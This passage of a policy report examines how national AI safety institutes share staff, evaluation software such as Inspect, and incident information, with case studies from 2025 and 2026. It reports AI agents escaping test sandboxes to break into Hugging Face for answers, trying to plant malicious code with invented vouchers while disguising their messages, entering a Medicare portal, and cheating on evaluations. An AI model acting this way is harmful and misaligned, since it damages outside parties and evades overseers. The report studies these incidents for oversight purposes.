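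A member of the British team who moved to another institute would leave behind much of what made the team effective. OpenAI had built special test configurations for the team, and the team had learned the system over several months. The tester may also have learned in confidence how the safeguards work, and might not be free to use that knowledge elsewhere. OpenAI describes its work with CAISI and with UK AISI as separate collaborations and mentions no exchange of people or findings between the two institutes.

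### Agreements with other institutes

Britain's agreements with other members have gone much the same way. In May 2024 the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024) promised "a new secondments initiative". The Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK on advancing artificial intelligence safety* said that the two countries would put measures in place for secondments and share computing resources. When they renewed the partnership in October 2026, the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) mentioned only "exploring staff exchanges". Nearly two and a half years after announcing a scheme, the partners were either still exploring the idea or had returned to it, since the renewal would probably have mentioned a scheme that worked.

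Britain and Australia signed a memorandum on 25 May 2026. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* says the memorandum will "open the door to staff exchanges". The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), published the same day, doesn't mention staff, but it does say that the Australian institute was still being established. Any loan of experienced testers would therefore probably have gone from London to Canberra at first.

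The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) does not include Britain, but its full text offers the most detail on terms. Cooperation under the agreement "may include" exchanges of talent between the institutes and between non-governmental organisations. The two departments had 30 days to name the officials in charge and 180 days to write a workplan.

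| Agreement | What it offers on staff | Other terms that would matter in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| US-UK, April 2024 | Explore exchanges | Information-sharing subject to laws and contracts |
| UK-Canada, May 2024 | A secondments initiative | Shared computing for joint research |
| US-UK, September 2025 | Exchange talent | Not binding; no commitment of funds |
| Australia-Canada, March 2026 | May facilitate exchanges | No authority to share classified material; each side pays its own costs |
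| UK-Australia, May 2026 | "Open the door" to exchanges (British announcement) | – |
| UK-Canada, October 2026 | Explore exchanges | Sensitive reporting through Five Eyes intelligence channels |

None of the published texts or summaries provides for emergencies. They contain no duty to answer a request for help, no deadline for a reply and no list of people who could travel. The British and Australian governments seem to have released only summaries of their memorandum, so it could contain an emergency clause, though they would probably have mentioned one in a press release about fast-moving risks.

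Britain's other recent agreements are looser. Under the Prime Minister's Office's *UK-Japan Frontier Technology Partnership* (2026), the British and Japanese institutes are to work together on the science of evaluation through the Network. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers sharing best practice with Norway, which is outside the Network, subject to "available resources". It does not provide for lending staff. Government Technology's *UK and Germany to work together on AI Security* reports a similar statement with Germany on research, testing and standards. Germany has also made an agreement with France that covers their two institutes, according to Telecompaper's *Germany and France deepen partnership on AI safety and security*.

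Some resources have crossed borders. BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* reports that Canada promised $1 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund run by UK AISI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri add that Britain often helped other countries set up their institutes. So the partners are willing to help each other, and the trouble seems to be the difficulty of moving staff between countries.

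### What a lent specialist would need

In the earlier example of a model that gives out attack code, suppose Australia's institute asks UK AISI for a specialist to check the developer's fix. The specialist could be in Canberra within two days but would take longer to become useful there.

If the work involved secret material, Britain would have to send a specialist who already had a security clearance that Australia would recognise, because vetting someone from scratch usually takes weeks or months. No published agreement between institutes sets up such recognition. Without a recognised clearance, the specialist could still test the public version of the model with public questions. Those tests might show that a repair had failed, but not how a hostile state was using the fault.

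The developer's consent is a separate matter because access agreements name the parties. The *Memorandum of understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities and security* is between Google and a British government department, and it promises UK AISI priority access. A British tester working for the Australian government would probably need fresh permission from Google to use that access in Canberra. A company in an emergency might agree within hours, since it would want the repair checked too. It might also refuse if it feared that the findings would reach a regulator. Even an established arrangement can fail, as happened when British access was interrupted for 17 days in autumn 2026.

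The visitor would also need a special account with the AI company. OpenAI's work with UK AISI shows that a tester who repeatedly tries to break the safeguards looks like an attacker, and the company may ban an ordinary account. The visitor's account would need an exemption from such bans and, for a thorough check, access to a version of the system with individual defences switched off. The host institute would also have to give the visitor access to its secure computers. None of the published agreements includes a timeline for arranging either kind of access.

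The two sides have to settle questions of employment and liability before a seconded employee starts work. The home employer usually keeps the contract, while the host directs the daily work. If the employee's test damages a company's network, the company will want to know which government is responsible. UK AISI's own incident in July 2026 showed that this risk is real. Under the Australia-Canada memorandum, each side pays its own costs and separate contracts cover intellectual property, but it has no rule on who is liable for a seconded employee's mistakes. It does allow the two departments to add further arrangements, so they could write these rules in advance without renegotiating the whole text.

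The hardest condition to meet is probably getting the home institute to release the specialist, since the UK institute would need the same person. Under the published agreements, the lender can refuse. A loan is more plausible when the crisis hits one country first, or when the lender has finished its own analysis, although by then it could send the results instead.

The few time limits in these documents suit ordinary cooperation. The Australia-Canada memorandum sets limits of 30 and 180 days, and the US-UK agreement of 2025 allows six months to set up a ministerial working group. OpenAI took one business day to fix the flaws that CAISI found. A staff loan that took a month to arrange would come too late for that kind of emergency, but it could still help if the work went on longer, as the British work on biological safeguards did.

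In a short crisis, it would usually be better to leave the specialist in London, where they already have clearance, accounts and the developer's permission, and have Canberra send its questions. The institutes would still need permission to share the answers. Staff exchanges make more sense before a crisis. A tester who had spent six months in Canberra would know whom to call there and how the host runs its tests, and would keep that knowledge even if recalled to London on the first day of the crisis.

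## Shared evaluation software as common equipment

During a crisis, the Australian institute can run a British specialist's tests while the specialist stays in London, as long as both institutes use the same software. The obvious candidate is Inspect, which UK AISI released in May 2024 as free, open-source software. Institutes have made more progress sharing software than lending staff.

### How Inspect runs a test

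The documentation for UK AISI's *Inspect* software describes an evaluation as a "task", a short program that combines a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset contains the questions and the correct answers or grading instructions. The solver produces the model's answers. It can be a single request to the model or an agent that works through many steps with tools such as a command line. The scorer grades the result by matching text, asking another AI model or applying some other rule. If the model will run code, the task also needs a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps the code away from real systems.

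One of the documentation's examples is a set of hacking puzzles like those in the Network's joint exercises. In each puzzle, the model has to find a string of text, called a flag, on a small Linux machine. The engineer's file lists the puzzles with their instructions and correct flags. It gives the model one tool for typing commands and another for running Python programs. The model may submit up to three answers, and the test stops after 30 messages.

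The engineer starts the test with one command that names the file and the model. Inspect prepares the sandbox and sends the instructions to the model. The model might reply with a command to list the files in a folder. Inspect runs that command in the sandbox and returns the output, and the model replies with its next command. This continues until the model submits the right flag or reaches a limit. The scorer checks whether the correct flag appears in the answer, and Inspect saves a log. Anyone with the log can open it in a viewer and read what the model did at each step.

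Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it, so everything that happens inside should have been started by Inspect. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes three types of sandbox, from simple containers for everyday tests to separate virtual machines for high-risk ones. A protocol helps evaluators decide how strictly to limit the model's tools, its chances of breaking into the host computer and its access to the network.

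### One test in several countries

In the example of a model that gives out attack code, one institute could write a task that requests such code in a few hundred ways and send the file to its partners. On the same afternoon, Britain could run the task on the repaired model, Australia could run it on rival models, and South Korea could run a Korean translation. Inspect works with more than 20 model providers, so the Australians would mostly have to change the model's name in the command.

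If every institute used Inspect, their logs would all have the same format. Inspect can also retry failed tests and extract data tables from logs, according to UK AISI, so one analyst could merge the results without reformatting them first. A shared task file would prevent many differences in settings, like those behind the gap in the pilot's maths scores.

Institutes that use the same evaluation software can still get results that are not comparable. In one of Inspect's standard scorers, the model under test grades its own answers unless the engineer names a different grader. If Britain and Australia ran the same evaluation file on two different models and left this setting alone, each set of answers would have a different grader. Naming one grader for everybody solves the problem, but someone has to remember to do it.

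In July 2026, the British and American institutes took only a week to publish a joint preliminary assessment of the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July. Kimi K3 completed a 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts. It reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. CAISI (2026) does not name the software used for these tests, but it was probably Inspect, which both institutes use for their evaluations.

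Limited access to the model constrained the work more than software did. Because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, the institutes could run only some of their cyber tests, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability came from a single set of 41 tasks. UK AISI planned to test it more fully once Moonshot published its weights, the numbers others need to run the model on their own computers.

### Who uses Inspect

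The United States is the only other government that clearly uses Inspect for its own work. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes Inspect as the framework CAISI uses to run evaluations, and UK AISI helped CAISI adopt the sandboxes. NIST reports that CAISI also influenced the design of Inspect Scout, a log analysis tool that UK AISI built with the software group Meridian Labs. The two institutes have therefore pooled expertise on a modest scale without moving staff.

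Other institutes probably use it too. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say its users include "several other national safety institutes", and UK AISI mentions "other government institutions", but neither names them.

Outside government, the evaluation company Apollo Research tried Inspect for three months and then abandoned its own framework. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, built its cloud platform on top of Inspect. In a crisis, engineers at both organisations could read an institute's task file immediately. UK AISI's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* also requires outsiders who submit tests to build them in Inspect and follow a common template.

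### The Engineering Playbook

An institute that installs Inspect still needs somewhere to run dangerous code, accounts with AI companies, and enough computing power. On 18 June 2026 UK AISI released its Engineering Playbook, a guide to building all of this. It has five layers:

- Evaluate covers the tests themselves, including Inspect.
- Isolate covers sandboxes and how strong they should be for each kind of test.
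- Connect covers the link to AI companies, with records of who sent what to which model and controls on spending.
- Run covers the researcher's working machine, data and computing.
- Scale covers the use of supercomputers to host the largest open-weight models.

The Playbook should save a new institute many months of trial and error. It won't help much if the institute first opens it during an emergency, because building a secure platform takes engineers and time. UK AISI also links to code only "where it exists", so an institute has to build some parts itself.

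The Playbook came out about six weeks before the security incident in UK AISI's own cyber testing. UK AISI has since tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run and reassessed how it designs them. An institute that copied the Playbook in June should check whether its platform needs the same changes.

### What does not come with the code

Institutes can openly share code, log formats and harmless tests. Interoperable Europe's *Inspect UK government backed open source AI testing platform* notes that Inspect has an MIT licence. This licence lets people copy and modify the software with very few conditions. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, has more than 200 ready-made tests of coding, reasoning, knowledge and other skills.

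The tests that matter most in a crisis are often secret. Evaluations related to national security need very sensitive knowledge that only governments have, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*. A partner could receive the program that runs such a test without the questions, but it would have to write its own questions. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a notice inviting companies to bid, asks for new evaluation tools that are private to the Commission, alongside existing public ones.

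Sharing evaluation code does not give other institutes the same access to models. UK AISI can switch off the developer's filters when it tests hacking skills because it is, in its words, a "trusted testing partner". If a partner institute ran the same task through an ordinary account, the filters would block some requests and the model would look less dangerous than it did in UK AISI's test. The two logs would have the same format, even though only one of the tests was run with the filters on.

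The Compare the Cloud article *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps* describes a wider version of this problem. RUSI, a British defence think tank, found that evaluators' access varies greatly between countries, companies and bilateral agreements, with no common framework. Institutes that want to run the same test in parallel therefore need to check how their access differs before comparing scores.

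### Computing power and secure facilities

No institute appears to have announced giving another access to its computers or secure test facilities. Britain and Canada promised in 2024 to share computing resources, but neither seems to have reported doing so. UK AISI's one-line descriptions of its agreements with the American, Australian and German governments mention joint testing, research findings, access to models and staff, but not computing. The descriptions are too short to rule out a private arrangement.

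How much computing power an institute needs depends on who runs the model. If the developer runs it, the developer's computers do most of the computing and the institute needs only enough machines for its sandboxes. If the developer has published the weights and won't help, the institute must host the model itself or pay a company to do it. The network attack test used on Kimi K3 allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt, so ten attempts by one model could use a billion tokens. UK AISI advertises "substantial funding and computing resources" to job applicants. An institute with a tenth of its budget would have difficulty keeping up.

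In 2026 UK AISI released optstop, software that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough and uses the saved computing on results that are still uncertain. It would be especially useful to a small institute with a deadline.

Secure facilities would be harder to share than ordinary computers, because an agent running on a platform shared by two governments might learn about the secret work of both. In April 2026 UK AISI reported an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on the institute's research platform. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

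It would be simpler for the institute with the computers to run the test for everyone, as Singapore and Britain did in the joint exercises. Each partner sends a task file and gets a log back. This also helps when only one institute has access to the model, if the developer allows it to share the log.

### The risks of a common tool

Institutes that use the same software can all make the same mistake. In the Network's pilot, Singapore's faulty maths score stood out because the other two teams had set up their tests differently. If all three had used Singapore's settings, they would probably have got the same score, which was too low, and their agreement would have seemed to confirm it.

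Inspect has had faults of this kind. UK AISI's changelog lists a fix for agent commands that could escape transcript recording and checks on output, and another for a log-reading function that missed questions added during a run. An investigator who relied on either feature could have missed evidence without knowing it. But a popular tool has many people looking for its faults, and one repair can reach all its users. More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect's code. For the few findings that ministers will act on, it would still be sensible for one institute to repeat the test with different software.

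A shared test environment can also spread a security problem. Paubox's *AI Safety Institute discloses cases of models acting without authorization* quotes OpenAI on an incident in an environment run by the company Irregular, which had told OpenAI of related incidents at other labs using the same environment. UK AISI has also warned that an agent might attack Inspect from inside a sandbox. An attack that worked against one institute could then work against any other that had not yet installed the fix.

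Another risk is dependence on Britain, since UK AISI and Meridian Labs develop Inspect. The licence would let other institutes carry on with their own copy if Britain lost interest, but they would need engineers who knew the code. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Inspect could become the industry standard only with sustained government support. Inspect Evals now accepts code only from people approved in advance, according to UK AISI's *Inspect Evals* (2026), though others can list a test that they host themselves. A partner institute that expects to make urgent corrections to the shared collection should get its engineers approved before a crisis.

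Public tests also lose their value if the answers end up in a model's training data, because a high score may then reflect memory. A model with internet access can even look up the answers during the test. NIST reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a puzzle this way three times, and o3 once, on Cybench, one of the sets of hacking puzzles in the Network's third exercise. Four cases would hardly change the overall results, but newer models may be better at finding answers. In July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

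Evaluators can look for cheating by reading the logs. CAISI had too many to read by hand, so it gave them to three AI reviewers with a list of known ways to cheat. Each reviewer scored its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases with an average score of at least 5. This works for cheating that leaves traces in the log, but an answer memorised in training may leave none.

The other answer is to keep some tests private. UK AISI's summary of the Canadian institute's advice lists both contamination and misuse as reasons to withhold sensitive material. Private tests are harder to pool, though, because every institute that holds a copy is another place it could leak from. The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 combined public and private tests, which is probably the best compromise for a larger group too. Every institute could run the public tests, and the few with the private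 ones could check whether the public scores were inflated.

### A crisis package

A ready-to-use package would let an institute begin testing within hours of a request. Much of the software already exists, and most of the gaps are in access, secret material and agreed procedures.

| Part of the package | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Test software | Inspect | A version that all members have installed and tried |
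| Isolated environments | Three types of sandbox | Secure facilities in each institute, or an agreement to share them |
| Harmless tests | More than 200 in Inspect Evals | A short agreed selection for emergencies |
| Dangerous tests | Private collections in some institutes | A published agreement on who may receive them |
| Common settings | Network guidance on automated tests | Fixed settings and graders for a crisis, including for agents and attacks on safeguards |
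| Tools for reading logs | The Inspect viewer, Scout and Transect, which helps people follow an agent's work | Staff in each institute who have practised with them |
| Report template | One planned in the European Commission's tender | A template that the Network has agreed on |
| Access to models | Separate agreements with developers | Permission for several institutes to test the same version and exchange logs |
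| Computing power | Each institute's own supply | A reserve that partners can use |

The members could try out the free parts when there is no crisis. Inspect can limit a test to 50 questions, so each institute could run a small public test on the same model and send its log to a partner. Any institute that lacked an account, a working sandbox or someone who knew the software would find out that day.

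## How governments responded to cross-border AI incidents in 2025 and 2026

Between December 2025 and September 2026, governments had to deal with four real AI incidents. Grok, the chatbot of the American company xAI, produced sexualised images of real people on a huge scale. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers around the world share models and data. Agents in one of UK AISI's tests acted against real people and organisations on the internet. Another OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government heard about it almost three months later.

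No institute appears to have lent staff, tools or analysis to another in any of these cases. Times in the table run from the start of each incident.

| Incident | Start | Time to detection | Time to notice to the victim | Time to public disclosure | Who responded | Help from another institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's images | December 2025 | No exact figure; governments reacted within days | No notice reported | No exact figure; users knew from the start | Regulators, prosecutors, ministers or legislators in seven countries and the EU | None known |
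| Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | Up to 5 days (Hugging Face); 9 days (OpenAI) | 9 days, though Hugging Face already knew of the break-in | 5 days (Hugging Face); 10 days (OpenAI) | Both companies and private investigators; police and EU authorities received reports | None known |
| UK AISI's test | 25 July 2026 | 3 days, then about an hour to contain | Within 10 days | 10 days | UK AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre, the code-sharing site GitHub | None known |
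| Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | No more than 55 days | 84 days | About 98 days | Services Australia, the Australian Signals Directorate, a government taskforce | None known |

The lack of mutual help isn't necessarily a failure, because none of the four incidents clearly needed more analysis than one institute could supply. UK AISI contained its own incident alone, and anyone could see what Grok was doing without laboratory tests. The incidents are better evidence of how fast information reaches a government, which has to happen before any institute can ask for help.

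### Grok's images

In December 2025, Grok users found they could upload a photograph of a real person and tell the chatbot to "undress" them. According to Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like*, Grok was soon generating thousands of sexualised images an hour without the consent of the people in them, some of whom were minors.

Governments reacted within days, each with its own measures. Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation. French authorities widened an existing inquiry and raided the Paris offices of X, the social network that carries Grok. India demanded compliance reports, and Brazil's chief prosecutor gave X five days to stop the sexualised content or face legal action. The European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok. California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist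 letter, and US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores.

xAI responded by blocking the images in places where they were illegal, so users in some other countries could still make them.

All of these responses came from bodies with some power over companies or some political influence. Most institutes have neither, and the facts were hardly in doubt, so it isn't surprising that they stayed in the background. They could have helped by testing xAI's block once it was in place. The block could fail if the system got a user's location wrong or failed to detect a forbidden request, and the Network's exercises had already shown that safeguards can be weaker in one language than in another. Several institutes could have tried the same requests from their own countries and compared the results. They would have needed legal permission first, since any request that got past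 the block would produce an illegal image. No institute appears to have published such a test.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never meant to release, running both in a sandbox with some safeguards switched off.

OpenAI had warnings before the break-in at Hugging Face. According to its technical report, a monitoring tool picked up unusual activity inside the research network on 27 June. Staff traced it to a hacking test, and the on-call team advised letting the test continue. On 5 July responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of an internal software service. They took the service offline, blocked some of the weak points and let cyber tests resume on 7 July. The next day agents reached the public internet through another flaw in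 the same software. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems, where they expected to find material that would help them pass the test.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own. It removed the intruder, told the police and published an account on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer, asking whether its own data was affected. A new alert on 19 July led OpenAI staff to look further, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed to OpenAI that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. OpenAI announced its role the following day.

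Hugging Face, the victim, had a log of more than 17,000 events, too many to read quickly by hand, so it used AI models to analyse them. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company reports that it first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the requests contained real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of days, and no stolen credentials were sent outside the company.

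Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose and check an open-weight model before they need it. An institute should probably do the same. UK AISI can have filters switched off for its tests, but a developer that agreed to this has not necessarily agreed to it for investigating a break-in at another organisation. In the first days, an institute trying to help Hugging Face might have asked OpenAI for permission before either knew that OpenAI's agents were the intruders. Institutes can use an open-weight model without such permission, and they could agree on the same one in advance to make their results easier to compare.

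Governments had little part in the investigation. OpenAI describes outside help from CrowdStrike, a security company, and from METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that studied how the models behaved. Fortune (2026) criticised the limits of this inquiry, noting that OpenAI had failed to keep about 10% of the agents' activity logs. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, compared the situation to an aircraft manufacturer restricting the inquiry into a crash of its own plane.

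EU and California law treated the incident differently. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that OpenAI notified EU authorities, while officials in California, OpenAI's home state, said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. Even the EU's rules did not require an independent investigation. In the US Congress, the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu publicised a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security intervene when a model takes risky action its developer did not intend. Senator Mark Warner had proposed, before OpenAI's announcement, that companies submit the most powerful models to the National Security Agency for testing before release.

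### When the institute is the source

A week after OpenAI's announcement, UK AISI found that it had caused an incident itself. In its technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), UK AISI counts 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 runs of two cyber challenges. According to the institute's shorter account, the actions occurred in 10 of those runs. The runs used seven models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions in 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in 35 runs.

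Most of the 19 actions belonged to one long effort by a single agent, which tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but it admitted that several of the actions came close to succeeding and failed only because someone was vigilant.

An institute can cause this sort of trouble because it is trying to measure a model's full hacking ability. A developer's filters would hide part of that ability, and an agent without internet access would lack tools that a real hacker has. UK AISI had therefore removed the filters and allowed internet access, so the agents did not escape any controls.

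Several ordinary mistakes made the incident worse. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules, which may have pushed it to look for solutions outside them. Nobody had told the agents what they must not do online, because this had seemed unnecessary with earlier models. UK AISI also had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. General security software raised the alarm on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff then ended the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour.

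Other evaluators had related problems with different causes. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler compared three disclosures from July and August. OpenAI's sandbox had failed. Anthropic's tests had reached the internet because of a configuration error and a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran them. Anthropic discovered this only by reviewing 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three organisations, beginning in April, and none of them had noticed.

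Institutes that plan to split dangerous tests between them would first need to agree on internet access and live monitoring. Five institutes running the same hacking task in parallel would get results sooner, but an agent at any of the five might affect a stranger's computer.

Britain's domestic response was quick. UK AISI shut off access to the tested models for all its users and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre the same day, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and to warn the people it had contacted. On 4 August it published its findings and said METR would review them.

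UK AISI's public account does not mention any private warning to other institutes during that week. A warning could have been useful because UK AISI describes its settings as common practice among evaluators, so another institute might have been running a similar test. CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks* reports that the next day, 29 July, OpenAI models in a test run by Irregular, a private evaluator, got onto the internet through a misconfiguration and exploited a real website. A British warning might not have prevented this, because Irregular already had reason to check its settings after the Anthropic cases and had not meant to give the models internet access.

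An outside institute would also have had trouble examining the evidence. UK AISI could see only a summary of each model's reasoning, which it cautioned may be less faithful than the reasoning itself. Anthropic had the full reasoning for its own incidents and found it very informative. The agent had also edited some of its public messages to look harmless. A partner institute would therefore have needed UK AISI's original logs, and ideally the developer's records, to judge whether the agent knew it was dealing with real people, which UK AISI could not determine in its first report.

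### Three months to reach Canberra

The Medicare portal case was the slowest of the four. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency, then entered Medicare's statistics service and retrieved public and non-public files. This happened on 18 June US time, which was early on 19 June in Australia. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records or personal information.

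Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out a timeline based on documents that a minister released to parliament in November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, during a review of billions of training and test runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, about a "security vulnerability", using an address for tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and opened the message on the afternoon of Friday 11 September. The agency began to verify the report on Monday and confirmed the weakness on Tuesday.

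Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, on the same Tuesday, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear until nine days after OpenAI's email. OpenAI had offered a briefing in that email, but Services Australia first asked the company for details on 22 September.

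The government had made the incident public by 24 September, when *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported it and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's criticism of OpenAI. The released messages show that officials had worried OpenAI might announce it first. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared its early findings sooner. By then its agents had reached four Australian government systems.

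About 98 days passed between the break-in and the announcement. OpenAI took up to 55 days to notice the break-in and at least 29 more to write to anyone in Australia. The Australian government controlled only the last 14 days. It could have used them better, for instance by starting to verify the report over the weekend or by calling its own AI institute on the first day, but even a perfect response would have left a delay of 84 days.

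Australia had signed its memorandum with Britain less than four weeks before the break-in. There is no public sign that it asked UK AISI for advice in September, although the institute would have been an obvious choice because its staff had just spent weeks reconstructing what a misbehaving agent had done. UK AISI had not yet resumed its riskiest cyber tests, but this need not have stopped it from helping to read logs.

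In another cross-border case, OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as a message board, and the company said nothing about it for weeks, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. This case also became public in September.

### The American order to report

The United States could shorten such delays more than any other country, because the companies involved are based there. But Axios' *Scoop* (2026) revealed that, as late as September 2026, the US plan for overseeing advanced models had no process for companies to publicly report incidents that a model caused before release.

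The administration changed course on 9 October, after an incident that affected its own systems. Anthropic told the State Department that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form and turned to the real one when that form failed to load. The department processed none of the applications. A model had also sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic had discovered the incidents in late September.

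The White House's Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force, responded with a statement telling all AI companies that they "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models", repair any harm, cooperate with law enforcement and put safeguards in place. It called this process "not optional" and said it would not tolerate delayed notification. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published the full text in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* and described the statement as a break with an approach that had been voluntary, at least in name.

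It is unclear how binding the requirement is. The task force cited no law and named no penalty. It referred to a memorandum of understanding with the leading AI companies, which suggests that its leverage comes from that agreement and from the government's general influence over the industry. It also did not define the two most practical terms, "immediately" and "incident". "Immediately" could mean an hour after the first alert or a day after the company is sure what happened, and OpenAI's explanation to Australia shows how much time can pass between the alert and that certainty. An "incident" could be any odd behaviour in a test or only behaviour that affects outsiders.

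Within days the task force asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, to design a process for companies to flag incidents to federal officials. The next day NIST and two security agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents. In November the task force urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. This could encourage earlier reports, because companies that expect to be fined for what they disclose have a reason to consult their lawyers before reporting. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that at the end of November companies were still deciding how, when and what to report.

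For other countries, it matters who receives the reports. The statement requires openness towards "the entities involved and the public", and a foreign agency like Services Australia would presumably count as an entity involved. But it doesn't mention CAISI, foreign governments or their institutes, and the only victims it identifies by nationality are "harmed Americans". If a company reported an incident in Canberra to the US government, the statement would not oblige the government to pass the report on.

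### Missing channels or differing laws

Just Security blames the scattered response to Grok on missing infrastructure, not a lack of political will. Governments have no diplomatic channel for a fast joint response to AI harms unless a case also fits an older category, such as cybercrime. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime has a 24-hour contact network, but only member states can use it, and only for law enforcement. Just Security proposes that the institutes, including China's, form a rapid response network.

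Grok is a weak case for this diagnosis. Every government involved already knew what the chatbot was doing, so they would have learned little from a hotline. A hotline also would not have given Ofcom any power over what xAI offered to users in another country. Governments acted differently because they had different laws and differed in their willingness to use them, and xAI adjusted its product accordingly.

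Just Security argues that coordination should have been easy despite American free-speech protections, because images of child sexual abuse are not protected anywhere. That is a good argument for images of minors. But if every country had already outlawed the worst images and governments still responded separately, the obstacle was probably enforcement and interest, which a new channel wouldn't change. Just Security partly accepts this, since its own proposal has each country respond only within its "domestic capabilities".

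The Hugging Face case supports the missing-channels explanation much better. When the two companies shared their findings on 20 July, Hugging Face said that the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers had appeared in its investigation. If Hugging Face had that clue when it went public on 16 July, passing it to OpenAI then could have identified the source up to four days earlier. Those days mattered because on 19 July OpenAI's agents were still gaining control of more of the company's own systems. Cyber response teams routinely exchange clues of this kind. An AI institute with contacts at both companies could also have passed the clue on, if Hugging Face had thought to contact one.

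The law explains more of the Medicare delay than poor communication does. OpenAI had Services Australia's address and could have used it in August, but it preferred to finish its inquiry first, and apparently no law required it to report sooner. A direct line between the British and Australian institutes would not have helped in those weeks unless the British institute already knew about the incident. Better channels inside Australia might have saved several days in September, though, and would have let the Australian institute start work while Services Australia was still checking the report.

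Both explanations apply to UK AISI's incident, in a milder form. Britain disclosed it a week after discovery without outside pressure, so secrecy was not the main problem. The institutes lacked a habit of warning one another before publication. They could have done so without a new law. They needed only a list of phone numbers and an understanding that recipients would keep the news confidential until then.

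Differing laws and interests seem to explain the longest delays and the sharpest differences, while missing channels seem to explain delays of a few days. A few days can be decisive while an agent is still active, as one was at OpenAI on 19 July. In Australia, the AI Safety Institute heard about the Medicare break-in around 19 September, three months after the agent's intrusion had ended.

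## The American hold on British access to new models in 2026

All four of those incidents involved American models, so an institute that wanted to help would probably have needed something from an American company. During 2026 the US government became more involved in deciding which foreigners could get it. In September newspapers reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. They reported a reversal 17 days later. Neither government appears to have published the request or its withdrawal, so much of this account relies on unnamed officials who spoke to reporters.

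| Date in 2026 | Event | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | US bars foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Binding order |
| 25 June (reported) | White House asks OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 | Request |
| 30 June | US lifts the June order | Order withdrawn |
| 17 July (reported) | Government approves who gets restricted models | Officially voluntary |
| Late July | UK AISI tests Mythos 5 | Developer's permission |
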